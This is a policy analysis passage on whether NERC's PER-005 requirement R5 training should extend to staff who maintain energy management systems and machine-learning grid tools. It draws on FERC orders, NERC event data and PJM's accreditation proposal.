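Suppose an engineer's model estimates from the weather that a line can carry 1,060 megawatts, with a typical error of 30. If the engineer subtracts twice the error to be safe, the limit is 1,000, and a flow of 1,020 is a violation. If the engineer subtracts the error only once, the limit is 1,030, and the same flow is allowed. The software does the arithmetic, but the engineer has determined the limit in any ordinary sense, so R5 should apply. It is less clear that R5 applies to a programmer who only codes a formula somebody else chose. The company should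 at least include in the training whoever approves the method and the safety margin.

**A data scientist who maintains a load forecast**

The data scientist is probably outside the definition, unless the same person also runs the next-day study. The data scientist doesn't coordinate outages or set limits, and supplying a forecast for an assessment is different from performing one, even though a forecast that is 500 megawatts too low could hide an overload in the next day's study. FERC also favoured a narrow reading when Associated Electric worried that the rule would cover staff with no direct effect on reliability. According to the Federal Register, FERC replied that it meant only people who did outage coordination and assessments under two named standards, or who set limits.

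R5 applies to each company's own support personnel, although the definition refers to "individuals" without saying who employs them. When FERC proposed to approve version 1, it similarly found that a transmission operator could not require training for operators who worked for another company. By the same reasoning, R5 would not cover a vendor's engineer who retrains the model at the vendor's office. It is less clear whether R5 covers a contractor who works in the company's own building and sets the model's limits, and the company would be wise to include that person in the training.

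NERC could not easily close this gap by rewriting R5. Its standards bind users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, and a firm that only sells software is usually none of these. A company that wants the vendor's engineers to understand its operators' tasks will have to require the training in its contract with the vendor.

### Why the rule leaves out EMS support staff

NERC has already considered a similar group, the staff who maintain the energy management system. FERC noted in Order No. 693, its 2007 order on NERC's first mandatory standards, that the people who keep state estimation, contingency analysis and alarm software running can affect reliability. The MISO analyst who forgot to restart the state estimator before the 2003 blackout was doing this kind of work. But FERC thought these employees' effect was "not as clear" as that of other support staff, so it told NERC only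 to consider covering them.

NERC later promised to do so within 24 months of August 2010. Its reviewers reported in May 2013, after searching a database of grid events that began in October 2010. NERC's *PER-005 Standards White Paper* (2013) gives their results:

| Events | Number |
|---|---|
| In the database | 263 |
| Coded by cause | 208 |
| Coded as possibly involving human error or inadequate training | 44 |
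| Human error or training actually contributed | 10 |
| Of those ten, involved the loss of EMS or SCADA | 6 |
| Of those six, attributed to training | 2 |

(SCADA, or supervisory control and data acquisition, is the software that collects readings from the grid and sends commands to equipment.)

The reviewers concluded that EMS support staff should receive training but that the evidence did not justify requiring it under PER-005. Arizona Public Service agreed in comments that NERC (2013) collected that September.

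The low count, two events out of 208, is weak evidence that a rule is unnecessary. Six of the ten events in which people's mistakes or training contributed involved these systems. Baltimore Gas and Electric had told FERC that EMS staff already received regular training. If that was true across the industry, the count may be low because voluntary training works, which is reassuring only while companies keep providing it.

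Another commenter, in a later collection from NERC (2014), pointed out that the same data would justify excluding operations support personnel too. NERC treated the two groups differently mainly because FERC had. FERC had ordered NERC to cover staff who plan outages and set limits, and had rejected the industry's objections. According to the white paper, the group preparing the new standard kept those staff in because it had no new argument for leaving them out. The standard therefore covers engineers who set limits but not those who maintain the state estimator, and the event data doesn't explain the difference.

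In June 2014, FERC found that NERC had adequately considered the question. It added that NERC "should reassess this issue" if later event analyses did not support the exclusion.

### Whether NERC has reassessed the exclusion

The exclusion still stands, and it is unclear whether NERC has formally reassessed it. NERC said in 2013 that it would revisit the question if training began to emerge as a root or contributing cause of events, and it has continued to analyse EMS failures.

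NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) examined the causes of 203 events. Analysts identified a root cause in 135, and about half of those causes concerned management and organisation, such as poor planning of changes. In one case, a company updated its model of neighbouring grids with data from its reliability coordinator. Nobody had recognised that the data came from a market system with wrong and outdated voltage settings, and the state estimator stopped solving. In another, network staff working from home interrupted the control room's data and didn't notice because they had lost their own connection. NERC thought including operations staff on the call could have prevented this.

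In both cases, support staff didn't foresee or notice how their work would affect the control room. R5 training is meant to teach something close to this skill, but NERC classed the cases as failures of management and organisation. A reassessment that counted only events coded as training failures would miss them.

The same analysis calls it "essential" for companies to develop and train skilled in-house staff. One reason is that vendors often fixed defects without explaining them, so the company never learned what had been wrong. That would be a serious problem with a machine-learning model, because the company would not know which past recommendations to distrust.

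Newer evidence may exist. NERC (2024) scheduled a staff presentation on human and organisational performance in its event data for a June 2024 committee meeting. NERC's *Agenda Reliability and Security Technical Committee* (2024) listed an updated reference document on losing EMS functions for approval in September.

Event reports may also be the wrong evidence for deciding whether the people who maintain machine-learning tools need training. Since April 2019, companies have had to report only a complete loss of monitoring or control lasting at least 30 minutes. Reports of losing state estimation or contingency analysis fell by 60 percent between 2018 and 2020. NERC attributed the fall partly to the new reporting rule and partly to real improvements, including support teams on site around the clock. Bad advice from a tool involves no loss of function, so it would probably never be reported.

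### Whether to extend the rule

The case for extending R5 is clearest for automated tools. If a tool shifts generation without an operator's approval, the last person to exercise any judgement may be the engineer who approved the model. Companies argued in 2013 that support staff didn't need mandatory training because system operators make the final decisions, but that argument fails for such a tool. With an advisory tool, the operator can still reject a bad recommendation, but may not have time to discover that the engineer set the margin too low.

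The training would also take little time, because R5 doesn't require companies to verify what support staff can do. For example, a company that gave four hours of training a year to each of the six people maintaining its tools would spend 24 staff hours a year, plus preparation time.

Opponents have reasonable objections. GSOC and GTC, two Georgia companies, told FERC that training more support staff would take time away from helping operators and could reduce reliability. The Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade association, argued that EMS staff have such distinctive skills that any rules for them should come from a separate project. The same is true of data scientists. Adding them to R5 would teach them about operators' tasks, but a company could comply and still have nobody who can test a model properly.

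It would also be hard to define who is covered. Including everyone who works on a tool would cover the person who maintains its database, while a definition based on job titles could miss the manager who approves updates. A better test might be whether somebody can change what the tool recommends or does without an operator's approval. That would cover the engineer who sets the margin but not a technician who replaces a server.

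In 2014, ERCOT, MISO and five other grid operators asked FERC to confirm that they could decide which of their employees were operations support personnel. PJM made a similar request, noting that the job has no standard description. FERC allowed them reasonable discretion only in deciding who fits the definition. A company can decide whether its data scientist's work amounts to an assessment, but it can't exclude an engineer who plainly sets operating limits.

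### PJM's proposal to accredit training programmes

PJM told FERC that PER-005-2 was unnecessary and potentially ineffective, and that accrediting companies' training programmes would work better. Reviewers would examine the programme and its controls instead of individuals' training records and separate pieces of training material. PJM asked FERC to confirm that an industry accreditation scheme whose parameters FERC oversaw could be an acceptable way to comply.

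FERC replied that companies could use accreditation if the programme also met every requirement of PER-005-2. A programme that replaced those requirements would need a revised or new standard.

Although PJM wasn't writing about machine learning, accreditation would let reviewers ask whether everyone who influences the tool has suitable training, including the data scientist whom R5 probably misses, without first settling who fits a definition. But a good programme can still overlook a particular person. If the engineer who approves model updates joined after the last course, that person's training record would show the gap, while a review of the whole programme might not. Accreditation would therefore work better as an addition to individual records than as a replacement for them.

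A company can train its tool staff without waiting for NERC or an accreditation scheme. It should record any voluntary training separately from its R5 programme, so that an auditor doesn't mistake a missed voluntary session for a violation. In one useful exercise, the engineer who sets the tool's margin would watch operators in a simulator try to catch a wrong recommendation before the deadline, first with a margin of 10 megawatts and then with 20.
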